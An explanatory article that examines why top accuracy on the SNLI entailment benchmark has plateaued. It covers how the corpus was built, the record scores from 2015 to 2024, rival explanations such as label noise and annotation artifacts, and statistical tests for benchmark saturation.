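# Why accuracy on SNLI-style entailment benchmarks plateaus: limited linguistic variation and the rival explanations

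## SNLI and its accuracy record from 2015 to today

In natural language inference (NLI), also called recognising textual entailment, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if it conflicts with the premise, and neutral if the premise leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presented the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of about 570,000 labelled pairs. Dozens of papers have since reported how many of SNLI's test pairs a new model labels correctly.

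The best neural network in the original 2015 paper scored 77.6% on SNLI. By 2019 the record was 91.9%, and the next 2.8 points took five years. A plateau is a long period in which the best reported accuracy rises little, whatever the cause. One proposed cause is that the corpus covers too narrow a range of wording, grammar, topics and types of inference. Other possible causes are wrong or disputed labels, patterns in the hypotheses that reveal the answer, a test too coarse to separate close scores, weaknesses in the models, and a loss of interest in the benchmark. Choosing among these explanations requires some knowledge of what the corpus contains and what a score on it measures.

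### Three pairs and their votes

The Stanford NLP Group's page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* shows five sentence pairs with the five votes behind each label. For the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport," all five voters chose entailment, though a strict logician might object that the males could be boys. Non-experts labelled the corpus without an annotation manual, as Bowman (2016) explains in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, so the labels record what ordinary readers take a sentence to mean.

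Another pair is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and "A man is driving down a lonely road." Annotators were again unanimous, this time for contradiction. But the sentences conflict only if they describe the same scene, since both could be true at the same time in different places. Bowman and colleagues regarded this as a general problem with earlier corpora. If one sentence reports that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic, the pair is a contradiction if they mean the same boat and neutral if they mean different boats. A rule that both sentences always describe one event would lead to absurd labels, because a report of a Supreme Court appointment would then contradict a remark about lunch. Bowman and colleagues addressed the problem by tying each pair to a single photographed scene.

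The voters split over a third example. Its premise is "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella," and the hypothesis is "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella." Three people chose neutral, presumably because the premise doesn't specify the kind of costume, while one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The correct label is therefore neutral, and a model that answers entailment is marked wrong, as it would be on the race car example.

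### How Bowman and colleagues built the corpus

The premises are photo captions, nearly all from Flickr30k, an earlier collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photos. The caption writers had not taken the photos and tended to describe their contents fairly literally. About 4,000 training pairs from a pilot study use captions from a different collection.

Bowman and colleagues collected the hypotheses from about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a photo's caption, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the possible one, and "The pets are sitting on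 a couch" as the false one. Because workers wrote one hypothesis per label, each label covers about a third of the corpus, and random guessing is right about 33% of the time.

Workers could phrase their sentences however they liked, but mostly kept them short. Hypotheses average 8.3 words and premises 14.1. A few workers reused one sentence for many different captions, and the project added a warning against this to its list of frequently asked questions.

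Bowman later tagged 100 random test pairs by hand to see what kinds of inference the corpus contained. In 47 pairs, the answer depended on everyday knowledge, such as the fact that people make snow angels by playing in snow. Another feature, found in 28 pairs, was a relation between individual words, such as "duck" and "bird". Three pairs had pronouns that referred back to the premise, two had idioms, and one had an inserted negation. A sample of 100 gives only rough frequencies. Bowman also named gaps in the corpus, which has no reasoning about tense or timelines and no opinions or beliefs. These gaps are more certain than the frequencies because they follow from the choice of captions, which describe single scenes.

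Workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a requested label, which became the pair's first label. For about a tenth of the corpus, some 57,000 pairs, Bowman and colleagues collected four more labels per pair, most of them from a closed group of about 30 trusted workers. If at least three of the five labels agreed, that label became the gold label, the one that counts as correct. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs. About 2% had no majority, and researchers normally leave those out.

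Every test pair went through this second round. Of the original 10,000, 9,824 have a gold label, and papers report accuracy on these. Recent papers such as *Focus On Facts* (2026) and *Reading Why* (2026) give the same figure, and *Reading Why* also lists 9,842 development pairs (for tuning a model) and 549,367 training pairs. Removing the test and development pairs from the 57,000 leaves about 37,000 checked training pairs, so more than nine in ten training pairs have only the label given by the person who wrote the hypothesis.

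### What a score on SNLI measures

SNLI is a static, crowdsourced dataset. Paid online workers, not linguists, wrote and labelled the hypotheses, and the contents have not changed since release. The Stanford NLP Group still distributes version 1.0. A spell-checked edition of the test set exists, but the group does not list scores on it because they are not directly comparable with the others. A fixed test allows models from 2015 and 2024 to be compared on the same 9,824 pairs, but it does not get harder as models improve, and its gaps and mistakes remain.

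The SNLI test is also in-distribution, meaning that its examples come from the same collection as the training data. No Flickr30k caption appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets, so a model cannot score by remembering a premise together with its answers. But the sets share the same genre, instructions and pool of writers, so a model that picks up the writers' habits will do better on the test, whether or not those habits have much to do with inference.

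The first experiments on SNLI already showed that a model's accuracy can drop sharply on another corpus. Bowman and colleagues tested their LSTM, a neural network that reads a sentence one word at a time, on SICK, a smaller entailment corpus from 2014. The network that scored 77.6% on SNLI scored 46.7% on SICK, while the same design trained only on SICK's 4,500 examples reached 71.3%. The SNLI-trained network labelled more of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. Bowman and colleagues thought this might be because the two projects had presented the task to their workers slightly differently. The SNLI training was still useful, since the network reached 80.8% after further training on SICK, higher than with SICK training alone.

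Stronger models still have this problem. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis in which BERT, a language model from 2018, lost significant accuracy on inferences unlike those in its training set. If SNLI is narrow, its training and test sets are narrow in the same way, which might well make the test easier. Anyone who attributes the plateau to narrowness therefore has to explain how it keeps scores down.

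### The accuracy record

The Stanford NLP Group kept a table of published test scores and invited authors to report scores that matched or beat the record. The table has 68 entries, the last from 2021. The summary below takes the best entry of each year and adds the 94.7% that Banerjee, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) reported in *First Train to Generate, then Generate to Train* for UnitedSynT5, a model trained partly on machine-written examples.

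| Year | Entries | Best test accuracy (%) | Gain on the row above (points) | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, at release | | 78.2 | | Bowman and colleagues' classifier using words and word pairs (their LSTM: 77.6) |
| 2015, year's best | 7 | 86.1 | 7.9 | LSTM with word-by-word attention |
| 2016 | 17 | 88.6 | 2.5 | ESIM with syntax trees |
| 2017 | 15 | 89.1 | 0.5 | KIM ensemble (best single model: 88.6) |
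| 2018 | 23 | 90.1 | 1.0 | Co-attentive network, ensemble (best single model: 89.9) |
| 2019 | 3 | 91.9 | 1.8 | SemBERT (next best, MT-DNN: 91.6) |
| 2020 | 2 | 92.3 | 0.4 | RoBERTa-large with a self-explaining layer |
| 2021 | 1 | 93.1 | 0.8 | EFL with RoBERTa-large |
| 2024 | not listed | 94.7 | 1.6 | UnitedSynT5 |

Accuracy rose fastest in the months after SNLI's release. By January 2016, Bowman reported 86.1% from Shuohang Wang and Jing Jiang at Singapore Management University. Their network compared the two sentences word by word, using a technique called attention, whereas the original LSTM had compressed each sentence into a single list of numbers before comparing them.

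After that, progress was uneven. The record rose by only half a point in 2017, through an ensemble, which pools the predictions of several trained networks. Researchers then raised it to 89.9% in 2018 by pretraining, which means training a network on large amounts of ordinary text before training it on SNLI. Pretrained models built on BERT added almost two points in 2019. Models also grew, from about 220,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in the first LSTM to 355 million in the record holder of 2021 and 3 billion in that of 2024.

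Record accuracy on SNLI rose 5.8 points from the end of 2015 to 2019, or about 1.5 a year, and 2.8 points from 2019 to 2024, a little over half a point a year. That slowdown is partly because a model that is already right nine times in ten has little room to improve. Progress also slowed when measured by error rate, but less sharply. The best model's error rate fell from 13.9% to 8.1% over the earlier period, about 13% fewer errors each year, and from 8.1% to 5.3% over the later one, about 8% fewer each year. The later gains were also small in absolute terms. The entire gain in 2020 amounts to about 39 test pairs, and a model with 94.7% accuracy gets only about 520 pairs wrong.

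The number of entries dropped far more sharply than the gains did, from 23 in 2018 to three, two and one in the years that followed. These counts are limited evidence, because the Stanford NLP Group calls its table an "informal attempt" at a catalogue and asks for scores at or above the record, which excludes more papers as the record rises. The table also omits some strong models. Banerjee and colleagues list scores between 91.6% and 91.9% for XLNet, ALBERT and DeBERTa, three pretrained models from 2019 to 2021 that have no row of their own in the table. Wizwand's *natural language inference*, a page that tracks published results, lists 93.6% on the development set for ALUM, which is also absent.

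No SNLI test score above 94.7% seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Don't Learn, Ground* (Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues, 2025) still gave that figure as the best result in November 2025, and it topped Wizwand's list of 694 results on the SNLI test set in June 2026. Wizwand also lists 100% accuracy under a separate "SNLI" heading but names no test split, so that figure is not evidence of a new record.

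In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (Aluguvelly, 2026), RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019, reached 93.12% on the development set with ordinary training. That figure is only loosely comparable with the 2021 record of 93.1% on the test set, but it suggests that standard training now comes close to the record.

Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Inference*, observe that researchers rarely use NLI tasks to evaluate large language models. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, likewise complain that developers now report general tests such as MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, and that NLI scores have become scarce. Their own comparison of five small language models uses three NLI datasets but not SNLI. With few people trying to break it, the SNLI record could stand for years even if the newest models could beat it.

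Accuracy on SNLI rose from 91.9% in 2019 to 94.7% in 2024, which amounts to about 275 more test pairs classified correctly.

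## The competing explanations and what each predicts

Banerjee and colleagues hypothesized that the performance ceiling on SNLI is "due to the limited variation and complexity within the dataset." They responded by training on extra sentence pairs from a language model, and in 2024 they set the SNLI record of 94.7%. Their hypothesis is the limited-variation explanation of the plateau, but "limited variation" can mean several things, and only one of them would explain why accuracy stops short of 100%.

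### What "limited variation" can mean

Limited linguistic variation can mean that the training pairs lack patterns that the test pairs need. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) describes a gap of this kind in MultiNLI, a later corpus with ten genres of English. BERT trained on MultiNLI was right on only 33% of certain pairs with relative clauses. In one such pair, the premise is "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" and the hypothesis is "The banker called the tourists," which doesn't follow. Adding about 400 training pairs with the subject and object swapped, roughly 0.1% of the training set, raised accuracy on the relative-clause pairs to 83%. But these pairs came from a challenge set, a test built to probe one particular weakness. A missing pattern lowers accuracy far less on an ordinary test, where it may hardly ever occur.

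Limited variation can also mean that the test pairs are too alike, or too easy, to separate good models. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) made this complaint two years after SNLI's release, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, which introduced MultiNLI. The best model on SNLI was already within a few points of human accuracy, leaving little room to compare strong models. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021) later found SNLI among the least useful of 29 datasets for telling apart the strongest models of the time.

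They described SNLI as saturated, meaning that the top models score close to the benchmark's ceiling and no longer differ reliably. However, similarity among items may not be the cause of saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compared 60 benchmarks and found no significant difference in saturation between the 14 built from templates and the other 46. Easy items would explain why scores bunch together, but not why they bunch below 95%, since the best models would get nearly all easy items right.

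Finally, limited variation can mean that an SNLI score is a poor guide to how a model handles language outside the corpus. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta et al., 2020) provides good evidence of this. In that study, RoBERTa-large trained on SNLI scored 92.0% on the SNLI test set but 61.8% on NLI Diagnostics, a separately made test that sorts its pairs by linguistic category. This is a serious limitation of SNLI as a measure of understanding, but it does not explain the plateau, because a model could score 100% on SNLI and still do badly elsewhere.

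### Why narrowness should make the test easier

Limited linguistic variation by itself predicts high accuracy, but it doesn't explain why accuracy would stop at 93% or 95%. If a corpus contained only sentences like "A dog is running," with ten animals and ten verbs, a model trained on it would soon get almost every test pair right, because every test pair would resemble thousands of training pairs. SNLI is much more varied, but the same reasoning applies because its training and test pairs come from the same collection.

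An early comparison supports this objection. Williams and colleagues trained and tested ESIM, then one of the best networks on SNLI, on SNLI and MultiNLI separately. It scored 86.7% on SNLI, the narrower corpus, and 72.2% on MultiNLI. Workers wrote the hypotheses in much the same way for both, and individual annotators matched the gold label about equally often (89.0% and 88.7%), so unreliable labels can't explain the gap. SNLI's larger training set may explain some of it.

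The known gaps in SNLI don't support the limited-variation explanation either. Williams and colleagues noted that reasoning about time, belief and obligation is "rare enough to be irrelevant to task performance" in SNLI, so a model that can't do it loses little or no accuracy.

This explanation holds only if the test has a long tail, meaning many patterns that are each too rare for the training data to cover well. That is possible, since Bowman and colleagues counted 37,026 distinct words in SNLI, and a vocabulary that large usually includes many words that occur only a few times. Nearly half the pairs in Bowman's hand-tagged sample also depended on everyday knowledge, and no training set could include every such fact.

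But each of these patterns would have to be very rare. SNLI has about 56 training pairs for every test pair, so a pattern found in seven test pairs should appear in roughly 400 training pairs, if both sets sample the same kind of material. About 400 examples were enough to fix BERT's trouble with relative clauses. If that is also enough for other patterns, each pattern that models fail to learn can account for at most about six test pairs. Models would then have to fail on more than 30 such patterns to lose two points of accuracy, or about 200 test pairs. "Limited variation" would also be an odd name for this problem, since the test set would vary more than the training data can cover.

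Two results count against a tail of this size, though neither rules it out. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large still scored 91.3% after training on a random third of SNLI, only 0.7 points below its score with all the data. It scored 92.2% when trained instead on the third of pairs for which the model's confidence had varied most during training. If many test pairs depended on rare training examples, removing two thirds of the examples should have lowered accuracy more. But the experiment can't detect patterns that are absent from the whole training set, and the model may have learned some of the rare ones in pretraining.

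The other result comes from *MERGE* (2025), which compared the mistakes of several NLI models. If the training data lacked a pattern, models trained on it should tend to fail on the same pairs. But there were only 16 SNLI problems in the study (0.7%) that every model got wrong. This count may understate the weaknesses the models share, because with three possible labels, at least one of several models will often be right by luck.

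### The rival explanations

A full explanation of the plateau has to cover both why the best models still miss about one pair in twenty and why the record has risen so slowly since 2019. Some of the rival explanations address only one of these.

Accuracy may plateau because some labels are wrong or disputed. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes annotation errors, which are labels chosen for invalid reasons, from human label variation, in which people choose different labels for valid reasons. *MERGE* gives an example of label variation. The premise says that a man and a lady "sign copies of books for people," and the hypothesis is "Two people sign copies of their latest novel." Three of five annotators chose entailment, presumably because people usually sign books they wrote. But nothing in the premise shows that the book is their latest, or even a novel,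 so neutral is at least as defensible. A model that answers neutral is still marked wrong. Across three NLI test sets, two thirds of the problems that every model in *MERGE* missed had high label variation.

Bad labels limit measured accuracy, but the limit matters only when models get near it. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are correct. The best model scores 86.13%, so label quality is not the limiting factor. SNLI models score much closer to the maximum, so a few percent of bad labels could account for most of their remaining errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found this effect on other benchmarks, with flaws in the benchmark accounting for at least three quarters of models' apparent errors in eight of 14. Almost every model still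 made some real mistakes after the researchers removed the flaws.

Bad training labels can also limit accuracy. In word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses, standard systems stayed between 79% and 83% for a decade. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that three of these systems improved by several points when the researchers used a large language model to relabel the training data and changed nothing else. Bad labels could be limiting accuracy on SNLI too, since most of its training pairs have only the label their writer was asked to aim for.

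An **annotation artifact** is a pattern in annotators' writing that reveals the label. For example, a worker who has to write a false caption may use "nobody" or "not", which makes negation a clue to contradiction. Artifacts mostly raise scores, since a model can use them without comparing the two sentences, but they could still contribute to a plateau. Accuracy would rise quickly while models learned the clues and slowly afterwards, and a model that relied on negation would misclassify an entailed hypothesis that happened to contain "not". More training on the same corpus wouldn't correct this, because negation usually does indicate contradiction there.

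**Weak statistical resolution** can hide real progress, but it can't keep accuracy down, because chance raises scores as often as it lowers them. With 9,824 test pairs, a score of 93% is uncertain by about half a point in either direction, so models that differ by a few tenths of a point are hard to rank.

Current models may be unable to make some of the inferences. Many of the gains in record accuracy came from pretraining and larger networks, which fits this explanation well. Even Banerjee and colleagues' result fits, because their method reached 93.5% with a 335-million-parameter classifier and 94.7% with a 3-billion-parameter one.

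**Less research effort.** The record accuracy rises more slowly if fewer people try to beat it, even if models improve as fast as before. Akhtar and colleagues found that many public leaderboards aren't updated regularly and may omit new models. The sharp drop in SNLI entries after 2018 could explain much of the slow rise since 2019, but it doesn't explain why any particular model gets 5% of the pairs wrong.

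### An error budget

Some simple algebra shows how bad labels and model mistakes combine. Suppose an ideal reader labels every test pair correctly. Let η be the share of gold labels that differ from this reader's, and ε the share of pairs on which a model differs from the reader. Let r be the chance that, when the model makes a mistake on a pair with a flawed label, its answer matches that label. If the model makes mistakes equally often on pairs with sound and flawed labels, then

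accuracy = (1 − η)(1 − ε) + ηεr

The first term covers pairs where the label and the model are both right. The second covers pairs where both are wrong in the same way, which also count as correct. With η = 5%, ε = 2% and r = 0.5, the test pairs divide as follows:

| | Sound gold label | Flawed gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the ideal reader | 93.1%, scored as correct | 4.9%, scored as wrong |
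| Model makes a mistake | 1.9%, scored as wrong | 0.1%, half of it scored as correct |

The ideal reader would score 95%, or 1 − η, which is the label ceiling. The model agrees with the ideal reader 98% of the time, but its accuracy is about 93.15%. To reach 94.7% under the same assumptions, a model would need an ε of about 0.3%, or about one mistake in every 300 pairs.

These values are illustrative. The only reason to think that 5% is the right order of magnitude is that Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, found that extra votes changed the majority label for 3.78% of the development set. The result is very sensitive to η. If only 3% of labels were flawed, a model with 94.7% accuracy would have an ε of 2.4%, eight times as high as when 5% are flawed.

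The formula's weakest assumption is that the model's mistakes are independent of the flaws in the labels. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, started from a similar assumption, but also derived upper and lower bounds on a classifier's true error rate for cases where it fails. The assumption probably fails on SNLI, because annotators' mistakes follow habits that a model can learn from the training data. As *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) points out, if the same process labelled all the data, high test accuracy may partly reflect a good fit to that process's systematic errors.

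Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, observed this in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. They compared 34 models on only those images whose original label was wrong and for which reviewers agreed on a better one. NASNet, a large network, ranked first at matching the original labels and 29th at matching the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first.

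A model that learns annotators' habits can score above the label ceiling. Suppose again that 5% of SNLI's labels are flawed and that a model misclassifies 2% of the pairs with sound labels. If it also reproduces about a third of the flawed labels, it scores 94.7%. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the record came from a model that reads almost perfectly or from a decent one that has learned the annotators' habits.

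Estimates of the ceiling can be wrong too. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) gives an example from image classification, where an estimate of the lowest achievable error rate was higher than an existing model's error rate. Such estimates rely on human judgments of how uncertain each label is, and those judgments can also be wrong.

### Results that would separate the explanations

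Four kinds of experiment could help separate the explanations: training on more varied data, relabelling, building a new corpus and testing a stronger model. Each needs care. More varied training data often comes with a larger model, as it did for the 2024 record. A new corpus may differ from SNLI in sentence length, topic and label quality at once. A stronger model may have seen SNLI's public test pairs during pretraining.

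Relabelling is the most direct test of the label explanation, but only if it corrects mistakes without changing the task's definition. *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022) relabelled part of SNLI under a stricter scheme, which changed 20% of the labels. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 91.85% on the old labels to 81.48% on the new ones. The model had learned the old convention and was tested on the new one, so the drop doesn't show that the old labels were good.

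The table gives the result each explanation predicts. Entries refer to accuracy on SNLI unless another test is named. "Relabelling" means correcting mistakes in the test set.

| Explanation | More varied training data | Relabelling | A new, more varied corpus | A stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited variation: training lacks patterns the test needs | Rises, mainly on pairs with rare patterns | Little change | Errors concentrate on patterns with few training examples | Rises if pretraining supplies the patterns |
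| Limited variation: test items too alike or too easy | Little change | Top models still bunch together | Wider gaps between models | Little change, but clear gains on harder tests |
| Limited variation: score says little about other language | Little change, but better results on other corpora | Little change in the gap between SNLI and other tests | SNLI-trained models do much worse on it | SNLI may rise without equal gains elsewhere |
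| Wrong or disputed labels | Little change | Rises where labels were wrong; disputed pairs remain disputed | A similar ceiling if annotators disagree as often | Levels off near the ceiling, or passes it by learning annotators' habits |
| Annotation artifacts | Level or slightly lower if the new data lacks the clues | Little change | Lower scores if the corpus lacks the clues | Gains mainly on pairs where the clues mislead |
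| Weak statistical resolution | Small gains disappear in the noise | Small gains disappear in the noise | Clearer rankings if the test set is much larger | Visible only if the gain exceeds the noise |
| Limits of the models | Little change | Little change, because most errors are real | The same kinds of error recur | Clear rise |
| Less research effort | A new record is possible because someone tried | No effect on the number of attempts | Fast progress while the corpus attracts interest | Current models beat the record once someone trains and tests them |

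## Statistical tests for saturation

Checking how much the top scores really differ is a useful first step before looking for the cause of SNLI's plateau. Statistical methods can show fairly well whether a benchmark still separates its best models, but much less reliably whether those models are close to its ceiling.

### Sampling error on 9,824 pairs

A model's score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. A score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool, and the standard error measures how much that estimate typically varies from one draw to the next. For a model with accuracy s on n questions, the standard error is

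SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n )

The 2021 record of 93.1% on 9,824 pairs has a standard error of 0.26 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 92.6% to 93.6%.

When a model labels 39 more of the 9,824 pairs correctly than its predecessor, its lead on those pairs is certain. The uncertainty is about whether it would also do better on another 9,824 pairs collected in the same way.

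Both models' scores contain sampling error, so a comparison is less certain than a single score. If each model had taken its own separate test, the standard error of the gap would be

SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² )

For models with accuracies of 92.3% and 93.1%, the standard error of the difference is 0.37 points, so the gap must exceed 0.73 points to be significant at the 5% level.

But SNLI models all take the same test. If the draw contains unusually many hard pairs, both models suffer, and much of the bad luck cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The only pairs that help to rank two models are those that one gets right and the other gets wrong. McNemar's test uses only these pairs, and Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe it as the standard way to compare classifiers on shared data. If the new model alone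 is right on x pairs and the old model alone is right on y pairs, the test statistic is

(x − y)² / (x + y)

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good.

The SNLI record rose from 91.9% to 92.3% in 2020, a gain of about 39 pairs. The Stanford NLP Group's table gives only total scores, so the number of pairs that each model alone got right has to be estimated. Card and colleagues fitted an equation to the answers of ten strong models on GLUE, a set of language tests that includes MultiNLI. It predicts the share of items on which two models agree as 0.414 + 0.582 × (the lower accuracy) − 0.466 × (the gap in accuracy). For the 2020 record, the predicted agreement is 94.7%, which leaves about 521 pairs that only one model got right. Given the net gain of 39, the new model got roughly 280 of these right and the old model 241. The test statistic is 39²/521,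 or 2.9, so the 2020 gain is not significant.

The same calculation for each record since 2019 gives the thresholds below.

| Year | Change in record (%) | Gain (points) | Gain needed on separate tests | Gain needed on the same test (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 90.1 to 91.9 | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 2020 | 91.9 to 92.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 2021 | 92.3 to 93.1 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
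| 2024 | 93.1 to 94.7 | 1.6 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Only the 2020 gain is not statistically significant. The 2021 gain is barely significant if the test ignores that the models were scored on the same test pairs, but comfortably significant if it accounts for this.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a simpler rule, based on more than 100,000 pairs of language models. On most tests, the standard error of the gap between two models that answer the same questions about equals the standard error of one model's score. At 92.3% accuracy on SNLI, that rule requires a gap of about 0.53 points for significance, slightly more than the GLUE equation. Half a point is therefore a reasonable threshold for SNLI.

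If the true gap is half a point, which is just large enough to be significant, a test will still miss it about half the time, because the observed gap will be smaller. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real difference, and researchers usually want at least 80%. Card and colleagues estimated that one of MultiNLI's test sets, with 9,796 pairs and a best score of 91.6%, could detect a gap of 0.67 points with 80% power. SNLI's test set is almost the same size, so its figure should be similar. Detecting a gap of 0.4 points would take about 26,000 test pairs, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap.

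Underpowered tests also exaggerate the gains they detect. In Card and colleagues' example, one model is truly two points better than another and the two agree on 90% of items. A test with 500 items would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. When it did, the measured gain would be nearly twice the true one on average, because only samples that overstate the gain reach significance.

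This problem gets worse as a benchmark ages. Card and colleagues found that, across the GLUE tasks, the typical gain was about a quarter of a point smaller for each additional point in the previous best score. The smallest detectable gain shrinks much more slowly, as the last column of the table shows, so typical improvements eventually become too small for the test to confirm.

The true uncertainty is larger than the basic formula suggests, partly because a model's score can change even if the test doesn't. Wang calls this prediction noise, as opposed to the data noise that comes from the choice of questions. A language model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. The kind of classifier that set the SNLI records normally gives the same answer each time, but retraining it with a different random seed produces a slightly different classifier. A single published score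 isn't enough to measure this effect.

SNLI's test pairs are also not independent. Each worker wrote three hypotheses for one caption, so the pairs generally come in threes that share a premise. If a model always got all three right or all three wrong, the test would contain only as much information as about 3,275 independent pairs, and the standard error at 93.1% would rise from 0.26 to 0.44 points. The real effect is probably much smaller. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, which has about three per passage.

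The record accuracy rose by 2.8 points between 2019 and 2024, which is almost eight standard errors even when the calculation ignores that the models were tested on the same pairs. Sampling error makes the entries from 2019 and 2020 hard to rank, but this slow rise is too large for sampling error to explain.

### The saturation index

Significance tests compare two models at a time. To measure how tightly a benchmark's best models cluster, Akhtar and colleagues built a saturation index, a single number calculated in four steps from the top five scores.

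First, the number of test items, n, is replaced by a smaller "effective" number:

n_eff = n^α, with α = 0.5 by default

Next comes the standard error of the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅:

SE_Δ = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff )

The gap is then divided by this standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ

Finally, the result is converted to a number between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²)

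If the five scores are identical, R is 0 and S is 1. As the scores spread out relative to the noise, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call values below 0.01 very low, below 0.3 low, below 0.7 moderate, below 0.9 high, and values of 0.9 or above very high.

Their study did not include SNLI, but the index is easy to calculate for it. The top five scores in the Stanford NLP Group's table are 93.1%, 92.3%, 92.1%, 91.9% and 91.6%. The square root of 9,824 is about 99, which makes the standard error of the gap 3.8 points. The gap is 1.5 points, so R is 0.40 and S is about 0.85, or "high". Adding the 94.7% that Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2024 removes 91.6% from the top five, which widens the gap to 2.8 points and lowers S to about 0.54, or "moderate".

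The choice of α matters even more:

| Top five scores (%) | α = 0 | α = 0.5 (default) | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93.1, 92.3, 92.1, 91.9, 91.6 | 0.998 (very high) | 0.85 (high) | 0.0000002 (very low) |
| 94.7, 93.1, 92.3, 92.1, 91.9 | 0.994 (very high) | 0.54 (moderate) | practically 0 (very low) |

SNLI looks entirely unsaturated with α = 1, where the formula uses the real size of the test, and almost completely saturated with α = 0, where it ignores size. Akhtar and colleagues chose a default between the two because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest tests would have dominated the comparison if the formula had used real sizes.

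That is a sensible reason when comparing benchmarks, but it makes the default index a poor test of whether particular models differ. The index treats SNLI as if it had only 99 test pairs. With so few pairs, the 2021 accuracy of 93.1% would not differ significantly from the 2015 accuracy of 86.1%, although the difference is clearly significant on the real test set.

Akhtar and colleagues' own checks support this. Changing α from 0.5 to 1 largely preserved the ranking of their benchmarks (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% kept the same label. The index can therefore show which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but whether it labels SNLI "highly saturated" depends on the choice of α, which has little to do with SNLI.

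The index fell from 0.85 to 0.54 in 2024 because one model moved ahead, while the next four remained within 1.2 points of each other. The test pairs did not become any better at separating models. The index is based on the distance between first and fifth place, so it can't distinguish a single leader from an even spread.

Other measures set a fixed minimum gap instead of a statistical one. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) excluded four benchmarks because the normalized gap between the top model and the median model was below 0.05. *Benchmark^2* (2026) divides the standard deviation of the scores by their mean and multiplies the result by the square root of the share of model pairs that are more than two points apart. Results below 0.2 count as a sign of minimal discrimination. SNLI's official top five get 0, because no two of them are two points apart. Even SNLI's yearly records,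 which range from 78.2% to 94.7%, can't score above about 0.05, since their standard deviation is only about 5% of their mean. By this measure, SNLI barely separates the models of 2015 from those of 2024, which is plainly wrong. The measure penalizes any benchmark on which most models score well.

### Stagnation, saturation and the 60-benchmark study

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation. A benchmark stagnates when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, and it is saturated only if those scores are also approaching its ceiling. A better kind of model may end stagnation, but a saturated benchmark leaves little room for improvement.

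The index doesn't capture this distinction. Akhtar and colleagues had no independent estimate of each benchmark's ceiling, so they used the best observed score, which puts the best model at the ceiling by definition. The index was 0.92 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems on which the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. It was even higher, at 0.99, on LiveBench, a test whose questions change regularly, although the top models scored around 79%. Akhtar and colleagues interpret the LiveBench result as stagnation because of the low scores, not the index.

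SNLI is harder to classify than either. Whether 94.7% is close to the ceiling depends on how many of SNLI's labels are wrong, and that number cannot be calculated from the top five scores.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The set includes GLUE and ANLI, a later inference corpus that annotators wrote to defeat the models of the time. Among the benchmark features that Akhtar and colleagues examined, age and test set size were most consistently associated with saturation, which was higher in older benchmarks and lower in those with larger test sets.

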